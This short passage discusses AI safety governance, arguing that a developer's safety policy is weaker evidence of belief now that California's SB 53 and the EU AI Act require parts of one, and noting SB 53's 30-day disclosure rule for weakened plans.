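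Keeping a safety policy is becoming weaker evidence of belief, because the law now requires parts of one. OpenAI based its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) on the definitions in California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. Under SB 53, a developer may still weaken its safety plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.
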